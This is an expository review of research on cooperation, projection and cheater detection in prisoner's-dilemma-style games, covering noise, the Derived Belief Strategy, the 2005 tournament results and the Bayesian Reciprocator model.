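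*Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) gives results for two experiments that Kelley and Stahelski published in 1970. Participants chose either a cooperative or a competitive goal. In the first experiment, 219 people played ten rounds, and those with a cooperative goal expected more cooperation than those with a competitive goal, by 0.99 standard deviations. In the second, 101 people played 30 rounds and the gap was 0.39, too small to rule out chance. Both figures compare average expectations, so they don't test whether competitors think everyone is the same. *Role enactment versus typology* (Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart, 1981) says earlier tests had left some doubt about whether the triangle hypothesis was valid.

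Pletzer and colleagues excluded experiments of this kind from their main analysis, because choosing a competitive goal is nearly the same as deciding to defect. They combined 33 other studies, with 4,793 participants, that measured people's concern for others separately from the dilemma. About half of these used a test in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger. One item offers three options: 500 points each; 560 for oneself and 300 for the other; or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. People who consistently choose the equal split count as prosocial, those who choose the most points for themselves as individualists, and those who choose the largest lead over the other person as competitors.

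In all 33 studies, prosocial people expected more cooperation from their partners than individualists and competitors did as a combined group. The gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.96 standard deviations, with a median of 0.41. Individualists and competitors did not differ significantly from each other. Expectations also seem to matter for behaviour, since they accounted for part of the link between concern for others and cooperation. Even individualists and competitors were more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to.

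These results fit projection, but they also fit the triangle hypothesis. A third account, the cone model, holds that everyone projects but individualists do so most. Pletzer and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish between the three accounts with their data, because individualists and competitors both tend to defect in social dilemmas. Expecting others to defect doesn't show which of the two motives a person attributes to them.

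An experiment by Robyn Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) shows how little such expectations may help in spotting a particular cheater. Dawes (1980) describes it in *Social Dilemmas*, a review of research on dilemmas with three or more players. In groups of eight, each person chose once, for real money, whether to cooperate or defect. If everyone cooperated, each received $2.50, and if everyone defected, nobody received anything. The incentive to defect was $8.00. About 31% of people cooperated in groups that couldn't talk or could only discuss an unrelated topic, compared with 72% in groups that could discuss the dilemma.

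People who cooperated expected much more cooperation from others than defectors did. Two other studies that Dawes reviews found the same pattern. If people had mainly wanted to take advantage of cooperators, those who expected cooperation should have been more likely to defect. Dawes connects the pattern with a fear of being the sucker, which leads people who expect defection to defect as well.

Defectors estimated the overall rate of cooperation more accurately than cooperators did. But they were no better at predicting which people would cooperate, and participants in general did this very poorly. Dawes compares the task to predicting coin tosses, where someone who guesses heads half the time has the overall rate exactly right but is still wrong about half of the tosses. An agent that knows how common cheaters are can decide how cautious to be with strangers, but it can't identify the cheaters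 from that alone.

The correlation between people's own choices and their expectations could also arise because choices shape expectations. Someone who has defected may justify it by deciding that others would have done the same. Pletzer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies, in which the correlation was the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. This counts against justification after the fact, although people may have privately made up their minds before anyone asked what they expected.

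### When projection is reasonable

Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone defend projection as a rational strategy in one-time dilemmas with an anonymous partner. On their account, people cooperate to the extent that they believe others will behave as they do. In *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, Toma and Woltin (2012) agree that projection makes sense when people have no other information.

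The payoffs that Stevens and colleagues used show how much similarity the argument requires. Let p be the probability that the partner makes the same move as the player. Cooperating earns 1 point with probability p and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of 11p − 10. Defecting loses 1 point with probability p and earns 10 otherwise, for an average of 10 − 11p. Cooperation has the higher average when

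p > 10/11,

or about 91%. In the game with payoffs of €5, €3, €1 and nothing, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%.

One objection is that the player's choice doesn't cause the partner's, so defecting still gives a higher payoff in a single round whatever the partner does. Krueger and colleagues rely on a theory of evidential decision making, which treats one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Someone who rejects that theory can still use projection to predict the partner's choice, but projection won't give them a reason to cooperate in a one-off game.

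A player's own choice is also rather weak evidence. Suppose a player considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it then counts its own inclination to cooperate as one observation, its estimate of that rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This adjustment is sensible, but 2/3 is still below the threshold in both games, so the player would need further reason to think the partner is similar.

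The benefit also shrinks quickly as observations of the partner accumulate. If the partner has defected ten times in a row, the same method gives a 1/12 (8%) chance of cooperation on the next move without projection and a 2/13 (15%) chance with it. By then, projection mainly makes a cooperative player too optimistic about its partner. The perspective-taking agent is a more extreme case, because it never gives its partner's past moves any independent weight.

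Toma and Woltin mainly object that people project selectively, in ways that serve their goals. In two experiments by Toma and other colleagues, participants projected their traits onto a partner more strongly when they expected to cooperate than to compete. In later experiments, participants projected when a joint task was likely to succeed, but not when it was likely to fail. Even when success was likely, they projected only if told that it would be due to their own characteristics rather than their partner's.

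These experiments measured traits rather than moves in a repeated dilemma, so they bear on cheating only indirectly. But if people also project their own moves onto a partner, they will do so most when they hope for a successful partnership, which is also when a cheater could take advantage of them. Toma and Woltin think that projection may wear off in repeated encounters, as people discover that the partner differs from them, and that cooperation might then decline. They leave this open, since growing trust could instead sustain cooperation.

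Assuming that a partner plays as oneself does is much safer when the two really are similar. Two deterministic programs with the same rules and the same inputs will always make the same move, so each can predict the other perfectly by computing its own move. The copies of the perspective-taking agent shared only their rules, so they could not predict each other perfectly. An agent that relies on similarity has to check that its partner matches it in everything the partner's decisions depend on, including memories.

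### Giving the agent more than one strategy

Stevens and colleagues think that their agent and Kennedy and Krueger's failed because each had only one strategy, or very few, to attribute to a partner. They suggest keeping perspective-taking but giving the agent at least two strategies, for example a cooperative one and an aggressive one. The agent would predict the partner's moves with each, see which predictions better matched the partner's actual moves, and choose its own strategy accordingly.

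Suppose such an agent could imagine being either tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. Both strategies cooperate after mutual cooperation, so the agent couldn't tell which it faced while both players kept cooperating. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat defects again and win-stay-lose-shift cooperates. If the partner has just defected while the agent cooperated, tit-for-tat returns the agent's cooperation, while win-stay-lose-shift, having just gained points, defects again. If the partner follows one of the two strategies without error, its next move after either of these outcomes is enough to identify which.

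Stevens and colleagues did not simulate this repair, and it solves only part of the problem. An agent with two strategies can still meet a partner that uses a third, whereas the modeler can learn patterns that it would never produce itself. Even with more strategies, the perspective-taking agent wouldn't have known what the self-payoff agent happened to recall in each round. Stevens and colleagues expect the same difficulty with people, whose play in these games is partly random, so even an agent that has the right strategy in its set will sometimes predict the wrong move.

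## Telling a deliberate defection from an accident

A prediction can also fail because the partner didn't make the move it intended. Researchers call these accidents noise, and usually model them by giving every intended move a small fixed chance, the noise level, of being switched to its opposite. The switched move determines the score, and the other player sees only that move. In another kind of error, the partner makes the move it intended, but the other player gets wrong information about it. In *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014), for example, each player receives a private "good" or "bad" signal instead of seeing its partner's move, so the two can remember the same round differently. Most research on accidents in the prisoner's dilemma deals with the first kind.

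### How one accident starts a feud

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, and in round 3 player A defects by accident.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | C | C | D (accident) | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Player B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 5 they swap roles, and they keep taking turns retaliating. With the payoffs that Stevens and colleagues used, each player alternates between 10 points and −10, averaging 0 a round instead of the 1 they earned before.

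Only another accident can end the feud. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating, but if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until the next accident. The two mistakes are equally likely, so in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half with one player exploiting the other, the same as if both had tossed coins. Less noise only delays this outcome, a result that *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) credits to a 1985 paper by Per Molander. At a noise level of 10%, the first accident comes after about five rounds on average.

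### Forgiving every partner alike

The oldest remedy is to forgive more. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, so B would have ignored the accident in round 3. It still retaliates when its partner has two accidents in a row. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, calculate that at a noise level of 10%, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing two accidents in a row and a 16% chance of containing three in a row.

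A cheater can exploit tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round, because the strategy retaliates only after two defections in a row. With the payoffs used by Stevens and colleagues, the cheater averages 5.5 points a round and its victim loses 4.5. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament, where it lost to TESTER, a program that could play this way.

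Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so a cheater can't time its defections to avoid punishment. Its feuds are shorter than those of tit-for-tat, but if it forgives each defection with a probability of 10%, an accident between two such players still leads to nine retaliations on average, unless another accident intervenes. Raising the probability to 2/11 halves the average to 4.5, but a permanent defector then earns as much as an honest cooperator under the payoffs of Stevens and colleagues. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, finds that the strategies that do best under noise tend to be the most forgiving, which also makes them easier to exploit.

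Two other remedies for accidents also have weaknesses. Two win-stay-lose-shift players recover from an accident after one round of mutual defection if each can see which move it actually made, but a permanent defector exploits this strategy in every other round. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own accidental defection without defecting in return, but this requires it to know that its move misfired, which it doesn't in some versions of the game.

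All these strategies treat a defection the same way, whether the partner has a clean record or is a habitual cheater.

### The Derived Belief Strategy

Au and Nau based their alternative on a British officer's story from the First World War, which Axelrod had quoted. British and German soldiers were standing in the open on their own parapets when a salvo of shells landed. A German climbed back up, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British could believe him because until then the German infantry had behaved as if it wanted peace. A record of cooperation can also help an agent interpret a defection when its partner cannot apologise.

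Like the modeler, their program, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), learns how its partner responds to each of the four joint outcomes. For each outcome, it has a rule giving the probability that the partner will cooperate next. It starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat.

DBS makes a rule firm, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, once the partner has responded in the same way several times in a row. Axelrod, an open-source software library that includes a later version of DBS, requires three matching responses. When the partner is less regular and DBS has no other rule to fall back on, it uses a weighted frequency:

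p = (sum of 0.75^age over rounds in which the partner cooperated after this outcome) / (sum of 0.75^age over all rounds that followed this outcome).

Here age is the number of rounds that have since passed. The weights help DBS adapt when its partner changes, but they also make p sensitive to accidents. After a long run of mutual cooperation, a single defection lowers p from 100% to 75%, and several accidents close together can change DBS's own move.

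When the partner breaks a firm rule, DBS therefore keeps the rule, goes on acting as though it were true, and counts the violation. If the partner follows the rule the next time it applies, the count returns to zero. If the count reaches a threshold, which was 4 in the most successful version, DBS decides that the partner has changed and makes all its firm rules provisional. It still uses these rules to predict moves but no longer excuses violations as noise, and it discards the rules once violations accumulate or a new firm rule contradicts one of them.

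To choose a move, DBS looks 60 rounds ahead and assumes that its current rules will hold throughout. With the tournament's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it calculates the value E of being in a round that follows outcome o as the larger of these two amounts:

- for cooperating, p(3 + E(CC)) + (1 − p)(0 + E(CD))
- for defecting, p(5 + E(DC)) + (1 − p)(1 + E(DD))

Here p is the probability of cooperation after outcome o, and the first letter in each pair is DBS's own move. Each E on the right is a value one round later, so DBS starts at the end and works backward. Since only four outcomes matter in each round, a table of about 250 values is enough. Tracing every possible sequence of outcomes for just 15 rounds would involve over a billion cases.

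The modeler could get stuck in mutual defection with a partner that plays tit-for-tat. DBS can escape by planning ahead. If it believes that its partner plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates even after mutual defection, because giving up one point now earns it two more in each later round.

### An accident and a real change, step by step

Suppose DBS and its partner have cooperated for 40 rounds, with a few accidents, and DBS has learned two firm rules: the partner cooperates after mutual cooperation, and it also cooperates after exploiting DBS. The partner then defects in round 41. The table uses the thresholds in the Axelrod library, where the fourth consecutive violation makes the rules provisional. DBS cooperates in every round up to 46.

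| Round | If the defection was an accident | If the partner has turned to permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Partner defects, breaking the first rule once | Partner defects, breaking the first rule once |
| 42 | Partner cooperates, as the second rule predicts | Partner defects, breaking the second rule once |
| 43 | Partner cooperates, and the count for the first rule returns to 0 | Partner defects, breaking the second rule twice |
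| 44 | Both cooperate | Partner defects, breaking the second rule three times |
| 45 | Both cooperate | Partner defects a fourth time against the second rule, and DBS makes its rules provisional |
| 46 | Both cooperate | Partner defects, and DBS adopts a firm rule that exploitation leads to more defection, discarding the old rules |
| 47 | Both cooperate | DBS defects |

In the second case, the partner breaks the first rule only once, because it and DBS never both cooperate again. DBS therefore detects the change from how the partner behaves after exploiting it. If DBS had seen too few accidents to establish the second rule, it would still be relying on its opening assumption about tit-for-tat and would start defecting two rounds earlier. DBS is therefore more patient with a partner that has returned to cooperation several times before.

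DBS loses 3 points in the accident. In the second case, it earns 5 points less than if it had defected from round 42 onward. That loss is small in a long game, since DBS would lose 2 points every round if cooperation broke down into lasting mutual defection. With the payoffs of Stevens and colleagues, DBS would lose 45 points by being equally patient, more than the gain from 22 rounds of mutual cooperation, so a threshold of 4 would be harder to justify.

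If the partner starts cooperating while DBS is still defecting, and continues long enough to change the rules, the search will lead DBS to cooperate again.

### The 2005 tournament

DBS competed in the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition. Participants submitted 157 programs and the organisers added eight standard ones. Each of the 165 programs played every program, including itself, in 200-round games with a noise level of 10%. The organisers ran the tournament five times. Programs didn't know how long a game would last or whether noise had changed their own moves.

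Au and Nau's best version, DBSz, came third with an average of 408.0 points a game. Seven of their nine versions finished in the top ten, and the other two in the top 25. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th with 388.4 points and tit-for-tat 33rd with 388.2.

The two programs ahead of DBSz, BWIN with 433.8 points and IMM01 with 414.1, relied on helpers. The rules allowed each participant up to 20 entries, and three participants each entered a team of one leader and 19 helpers. The programs in a team identified each other by a prearranged series of opening moves. From then on the helper cooperated while the leader defected, so the leader could earn 5 points a round and the helper nothing. Helpers defected against programs outside the team to hold down their scores. BWIN exploited its helpers in 64% of their rounds together, and IMM01 did so in 47%. The third team's leader missed the top 25, and it and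 its helpers both defected in 77% of their rounds.

The 20 members of BWIN's team averaged 379.9 and those of IMM01's team averaged 351.7, both lower than every version of DBS and even tit-for-tat. The leaders' scores thus came from transfers within their teams, at a loss to the teams as a whole. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) recalculated the scores with some of each team's helpers left out. On average, DBSz overtook IMM01 once three helpers were removed from each team, and it overtook BWIN once nine were removed.

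Au had also submitted 20 programs himself, so he checked whether they had helped DBSz in the same way. When he left out most of them, the scores of most other leading programs fell too, which suggests that his entries had cooperated widely instead of favouring one leader.

The next table covers only games against the 105 programs outside the three teams. The last column follows from the percentages and the payoffs.

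| Strategy | Both cooperate | Only the strategy cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSz | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |

DBSz achieved about as much mutual cooperation as tit-for-two-tats, and its partners exploited it less often. Its patience helped especially with tit-for-tat and similar partners. In a noisy game, an agent that tries to cooperate in every round should earn about 528 points against tit-for-tat, while two tit-for-tat players should earn roughly 450 each. Two agents that both try to cooperate in every round should earn about 578 each. Au found that DBSz's scores against cooperative programs clustered around 530 and 580, so it seems to have avoided setting off repeated retaliation in most of those games.

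The results of an entry called LSF are some evidence that the firm rules mattered. LSF learned from weighted frequencies without checking for noise, and finished around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two. But it also had its own rule for forgiving a partner after mutual defection, so the noise check wasn't the only difference.

DBS also did well in later tournaments with other entrants. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) compared a large collection of strategies, including some trained by computer specifically for noisy games. With 5% noise, DBS had the highest median score, although it took six times as long to run as one of the leading trained strategies. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that DBS ranked first of 176 in that tournament and twelfth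 in the version without noise. It was the best human-designed strategy in both versions.

### Partners that DBS misjudges

DBS needs partners that behave regularly. It can't form firm rules about a partner that moves at random, so it can't tell which of that partner's moves are accidents. Many programs in these tournaments behave regularly, as Au and Nau point out, but people are less consistent.

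Four rules may also be too few to describe a partner that follows a fixed strategy. Tit-for-two-tats responds to the last two rounds, while DBS's rules use only the last one. If DBS defected and its partner cooperated in the last round, tit-for-two-tats will cooperate or defect depending on the round before. DBS can record only a probability, such as two thirds, so it mistakes the fixed strategy for randomness. More detailed rules would capture the strategy, but each would apply less often, and DBS might not get enough examples within one game.

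The more serious weakness is that a cheater can make deliberate defections look like accidents. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that usually plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation, then resets DBS's count by cooperating. The partner that defects in every tenth round, which could exploit the modeler, would escape DBS's noise check for the same reason.

Counting a partner's defections over the whole game won't necessarily reveal whether it is cheating. At a noise level of 10%, an honest tit-for-tat player facing a constant cooperator defects about 36 times in 200 rounds. About half of these defections are its own accidents, and the rest are retaliation for the cooperator's accidents. At the same noise level, a cheater that ignored its partner's accidents and deliberately defected in a random tenth of rounds would also defect about 36 times. An agent that could see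 its own accidents could tell the two apart, because the honest player's retaliation would follow them, but programs in the 2005 tournament couldn't see theirs.

Au and Nau suggest that agents could agree on a way to report accidents, but they doubt that any such system could be reliable between agents that don't fully trust each other. A hypocrite could report its deliberate defections as accidents.

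### When both players try to infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock tested an agent that estimates what its partner meant to do from the partner's move and past behavior, and from how common accidents are. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent that treats every move as intentional. Both agents learned their partner's habits during games of 5,000 rounds, played at noise levels from 0 to 25% with the same payoffs as the 2005 tournament.

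Mahadew and Shock report that the agent that infers intentions consistently outperformed tit-for-tat, except at the highest noise level, where the two performed about equally. The advantage may be small. In the shorter games used to choose the agents' settings, the scores of the two chosen versions never differed by more than 0.04 points a round at these noise levels, and neither was always ahead. The comparison also favours the agent that infers intentions, because only that agent was given the true noise level.

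When two copies of the intention-inferring agent played each other, they cooperated well at 5% noise. Between 10% and 15% noise, mutual cooperation fell to 25% of rounds, and they scored less than a pair of the simpler agents.

The copies were still as good at recognising accidents as before. At every noise level that Mahadew and Shock checked, the agent could attribute up to two defections in five rounds to noise and would rarely have confused a cooperative partner with a hostile one. But each copy sometimes retaliated after an accident, and the other correctly recognised the retaliation as deliberate. Each therefore learned to expect less cooperation. This expectation was well founded, and the copy's own retaliation was part of the reason. The estimated chance that a cooperative partner would still mean to cooperate one round later was 91% at 10% noise and 76% at 15%. Over the five rounds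 that the agent planned ahead, these figures imply a 61% chance of continued cooperation at 10% noise and a 26% chance at 15%.

Slower learning made the collapse less likely. At 10% noise, pairs that updated their model of the partner every 50 rounds scored 2.76 points a round, compared with 1.93 for pairs that updated it every five rounds. DBS also delays changing its model, and at the same noise level it scored around 580 against other versions of itself, or about 2.9 points a round.

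## Inferring what kind of partner one faces

The modeler and DBS learn how a partner responds to each joint outcome but not what the partner is trying to achieve, so what they learn is useful only in the game where they learned it. An agent that infers what its partner wants can also predict that partner's behavior in games the two have never played. A hypothesis about what motivates a partner is called a type, and an agent can use the partner's moves to judge how likely each type is.

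*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about a partner's payoff only as far as it believes that the partner cares about others in the same way. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

### Caring about partners of the same type

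A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. For the Bayesian Reciprocator, the number is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ · Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ).

Here i is the agent, and the sum runs over every other player j. Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the points that i and j get from an action. Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ) is the probability i assigns to j having the same utility function. The agent values a partner's points as much as its own if it is certain that they share a utility function, and ignores them if it is certain that they don't.

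Two other types are simpler. A selfish player counts only its own points, so Uᵢ = Rᵢ. An altruistic player counts everyone's points equally, whatever the others are like, so Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ. All three types choose the action with the highest utility, and no player can see another's utility function.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the players take turns to decide. The player whose turn it is can give, which costs it 1 point and brings its partner 3, or keep, which changes nothing. If B is the agent's belief that its partner is of the same type, giving has a utility of −1 + 3B and keeping has a utility of 0. The agent therefore gives only when

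B > 1/3.

The Bayesian Reciprocator helps when B > c/b, where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit to the partner, and B is the probability it assigns to the partner being a fellow reciprocator. It therefore accepts a higher cost for the same benefit when it is more confident in its partner. The repeated donation game had the same threshold for cooperation, but it applied to the probability of another round. The Bayesian Reciprocator chooses the action with the highest utility in the current game, without planning for later rounds, and it reciprocates because its beliefs change with its partner's behaviour.

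### What one refusal reveals

After each of the partner's moves, the agent updates its belief in every type:

new Bᵢⱼ(U) ∝ P(aⱼ | U, G, Bⱼᵢ) × old Bᵢⱼ(U).

U is now any of the candidate utility functions, aⱼ is the move the partner made, and G is the game (the available actions and their payoffs). Bⱼᵢ stands for the partner's beliefs about the agent. The factor P is the likelihood, the probability that a partner with utility function U and those beliefs would have made this move. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

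The likelihood also allows for accidental moves, which have a small probability ε. In most of their simulations, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set ε to 0.025. In the two-option game, a type that intends to give then gives with a probability of 0.975 and keeps with a probability of 0.025. (Their printed formula divides ε by the total number of actions, which would leave the two probabilities short of 1, so the figures here assign all of ε to the unintended move.)

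Suppose Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, is partnered with Alice. He starts with a 0.5 probability that Alice is also a reciprocator, 0.25 that she is selfish, and 0.25 that she is altruistic. These starting beliefs resemble projection, but Alice's moves can overturn them. Alice moves first and chooses to keep.

A reciprocator in her place, with the same starting beliefs about Bob, would have intended to give, because 0.5 is above 1/3. So would an altruist. Only a selfish player would have intended to keep. Bob multiplies each starting belief by the likelihood of a refusal:

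- reciprocator: 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125
- selfish: 0.25 × 0.975 = 0.24375
- altruistic: 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.00625

The total is 0.2625. Bob divides by this total and concludes that Alice is a reciprocator with probability 4.8%, selfish with probability 92.9% and altruistic with probability 2.4%. Since 4.8% is below one third, he keeps on his own turn.

The table shows this case and three others, each starting from the same beliefs.

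| What happens | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic | Bob's next intended move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice opens by keeping | 4.8% | 92.9% | 2.4% | keep |
| Alice opens by giving | 66.1% | 0.8% | 33.1% | give |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 66.1% | 33.1% | 0.8% | give |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 4.8% | 2.4% | 92.9% | keep |

An early refusal is more likely than a later one to make Bob stop giving. As long as Bob keeps giving, both a reciprocator and an altruist would intend to give every time. Each gift from Alice therefore makes selfishness 39 times less likely relative to the other two types, and each refusal makes it 39 times more likely, because 0.975/0.025 = 39. A gift and a refusal cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. When the counts are equal, Bob's belief that Alice is a reciprocator is 50%, and he still gives. When refusals lead by one,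 it is 4.8%, and he stops. So he tolerates as many refusals as he has received gifts. He would be more lenient if accidents were more common, and with ε above 25% he would forgive even an opening refusal.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance people attach to first impressions. Generous tit-for-tat makes no such distinction between early and late defections.

### A refusal that answers a refusal

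In the third row of the table, Alice also refuses, yet Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator goes up. Bob had refused first, perhaps by accident, so from Alice's point of view he was 92.9% likely to be selfish. A reciprocator in her place would have refused, and so would a selfish player. Her refusal therefore fits both types equally well and is evidence only against her being an altruist.

The pair can recover quickly as a result. At 66.1%, Bob gives on his next turn. His gift cancels out his earlier refusal, so Alice's belief returns to 50% and she gives as well. Each player has lost one gift because of the accident. The same accident would have started a feud between two tit-for-tat players.

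Bob can interpret Alice's refusal correctly only because he considers what she believed about him. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, simulated an agent that lacks this ability. It infers a single number λ, the weight its partner puts on other players' payoffs, where 0 means selfish, positive values mean altruistic and negative values mean spiteful. It assumes that λ never changes and that the partner expects the agent to make either move with equal probability. When a selfish agent of this kind played tit-for-tat in a series of prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs, it concluded that tit-for-tat was selfish, even though tit-for-tat was copying the agent's own defections. The triangle hypothesis attributes the same mistake to competitive people.

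Reasoning about a partner's beliefs leads to a regress. Whether Alice would give depends on what she thinks of Bob. Her opinion of Bob depends on how she interpreted his moves, which depends on what she thinks he thought of her, and so on. The usual solution is to stop after a fixed number of levels and assume that the player at the bottom does not learn. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that such approximations can produce unstable and conflicting beliefs. The number of models also grows exponentially with the number of levels, since Alice has to model Bob modelling Carl modelling Alice.

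They avoid the regress by assuming common knowledge, which means that both players saw the same moves, know that they did, know that the other knows it, and so on. Bob then needs only one calculation to find out what Alice thinks of him: he works out what an outside observer would believe after seeing exactly what he and Alice both saw. If Alice does the same, she arrives at the same beliefs, so a single shared set of beliefs replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

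In a larger population, the agent keeps one set of beliefs for each group of players that has observed something together. This takes little computation when interactions are entirely private or entirely public. But if different players witness different events, the number of groups can reach 2^n for n players, or 1,024 for ten players.

The shortcut fails when two players think they saw the same move but saw different ones. In simulations where players met only once but could watch each other, the Bayesian Reciprocator could sustain cooperation even when more than 20% of moves were accidental, provided that enough interactions were public. But selfish players took over once players misperceived 7.5% of moves. Misperceptions do more harm because they lead each player to misjudge what the others believe, whereas an accidental move misleads everyone in the same way, so their beliefs still agree.

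### Results in evolving populations

To test whether the Bayesian Reciprocator could spread, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues placed it in a population of ten with selfish and altruistic players. At each step, a randomly chosen player copied another player's type. Types with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and one time in a thousand the player switched to a random type instead. They measured a type's success by its average share of the population in the long run.

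The players faced a different game each round. One of them either gave nothing or chose from a new set of gifts, with random numbers of points lost by the giver and gained by the receiver. A typical gift took 1 point from the giver and brought the receiver about 6. Tit-for-tat and similar strategies can't play such a game, because no option is labelled "cooperate" or "defect".

At an error rate of 2.5%, selfish players had the largest share of the population when a pair met only once or twice, and the Bayesian Reciprocator did when a pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, it stayed ahead of selfish players at error rates up to nearly 30%. When errors were more common, the players needed longer games because each move carried less information. In a large range of settings, the Bayesian Reciprocator made up more than half the population, and average payoffs were high wherever it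 was common. It also did better than a type that tries to keep its total payoff equal to its partner's.

Giving helps the agent only if it can identify selfish players quickly, which it usually did within a few rounds. It took longer to tell altruists from fellow reciprocators, because both start by cooperating. Watching other players' interactions made this easier, since altruists keep giving to players everyone knows are selfish.

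In a second contest, the Bayesian Reciprocator played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against standard strategies in a population of 100. Its rivals were always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, an extortion strategy that tries to get more than its partner, and Forgiver, which defects once after being exploited and then cooperates again. Before the Bayesian Reciprocator joined, always-defect was the most common strategy unless accidents were rare or cooperation was very beneficial. In those conditions, win-stay-lose-shift was the most common when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver was the most common when they took turns.

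Once added, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common strategy in both versions of the game under nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation among the standard strategies broke down once the error rate passed 10%, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still came out ahead at error rates of 20% to 30%. It also stayed ahead when Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added every deterministic strategy that depends only on the last round.

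Always-defect still won when games were very short, when accidents were very frequent, or when the benefit of cooperation barely exceeded its cost. The payoffs that Stevens and colleagues used, b = 11 and c = 9, show how a low benefit can prevent cooperation. The agent needs a belief of more than 9/11, or 82%, before it will cooperate. If it starts at 50% and considers only the three types above, it defects. It knows that a fellow reciprocator would also defect, so its partner's defections don't help it tell a reciprocator from a selfish player. Its belief can never rise above two thirds, and two such agents would intend to defect in every round. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their results are robust to the starting belief, but with these payoffs the agent has to start with a high belief to cooperate.

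Inferring what a partner wants also seems more useful when games vary. In the simulations by Qi and Vul, tit-for-tat took over the population when every game was a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs varied. When the games could have any payoffs, tit-for-tat died out first, and the selfish agent that inferred its partner's λ eventually dominated. That agent used its knowledge only to increase its own payoff, so these simulations support inference as a way to predict partners, not specifically to cooperate with them.

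### Partners that are not on the list

An agent using Bayes' rule can only divide its belief among the types of partner it already considers. In the contests above, the Bayesian Reciprocator's starting list included every rival it would meet, and it used the true error rate. An agent facing strangers has neither a complete list nor the true error rate.

Suppose that Bob considers only the three types and Alice alternates between giving and keeping, starting with a gift. Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator rises to 66.1% after each gift and returns to 50% after each refusal. It never falls below one third, so he gives every time. Over two turns each, Alice gets 5 points and Bob gets 1, whereas each would have got 4 if both had always given. Alice's behaviour fits none of Bob's types. A reciprocator or an altruist would be extremely unlikely to refuse ten times in twenty turns by accident,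 and a selfish player would be just as unlikely to give ten times by accident. But the rule compares the types only with each other, so an agent needs a separate check to notice that they all fit badly.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the behaviour of a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting it, and that a cheater who looks cooperative would reveal itself after a few defections. This is plausible for a partner that cooperates at first and then becomes permanently selfish. The alternating partner escapes detection by making up for each defection with a gift. They suggest that an agent could learn new types of partner as it goes along, but did not build one that does.

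Even a small gap in the list of types can hurt an agent's results. The agents built by Qi and Vul had no type for tit-for-tat or for other agents that reason about their partners. When all games were symmetric, the selfish agent that inferred λ did better than one that made no inferences if the partner had a fixed λ, but worse against tit-for-tat or another inferring agent. Qi and Vul attribute the worse results mainly to wrong predictions. Some moves reveal little even when the right type is on the list. Any partner with a negative λ always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, apart from random variation, so the agent couldn't tell how spiteful such a partner was until it played other games.

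### How the Reciprocator treats altruists

The agent's utility function gives weight only to partners of the same type, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator". It gives no weight to an altruist's payoff, even though the altruist cares about the agent's. If Bob becomes certain that Alice is an altruist, B is 0 and he keeps every time while she continues to give, which makes him a cheater by the definition used here.

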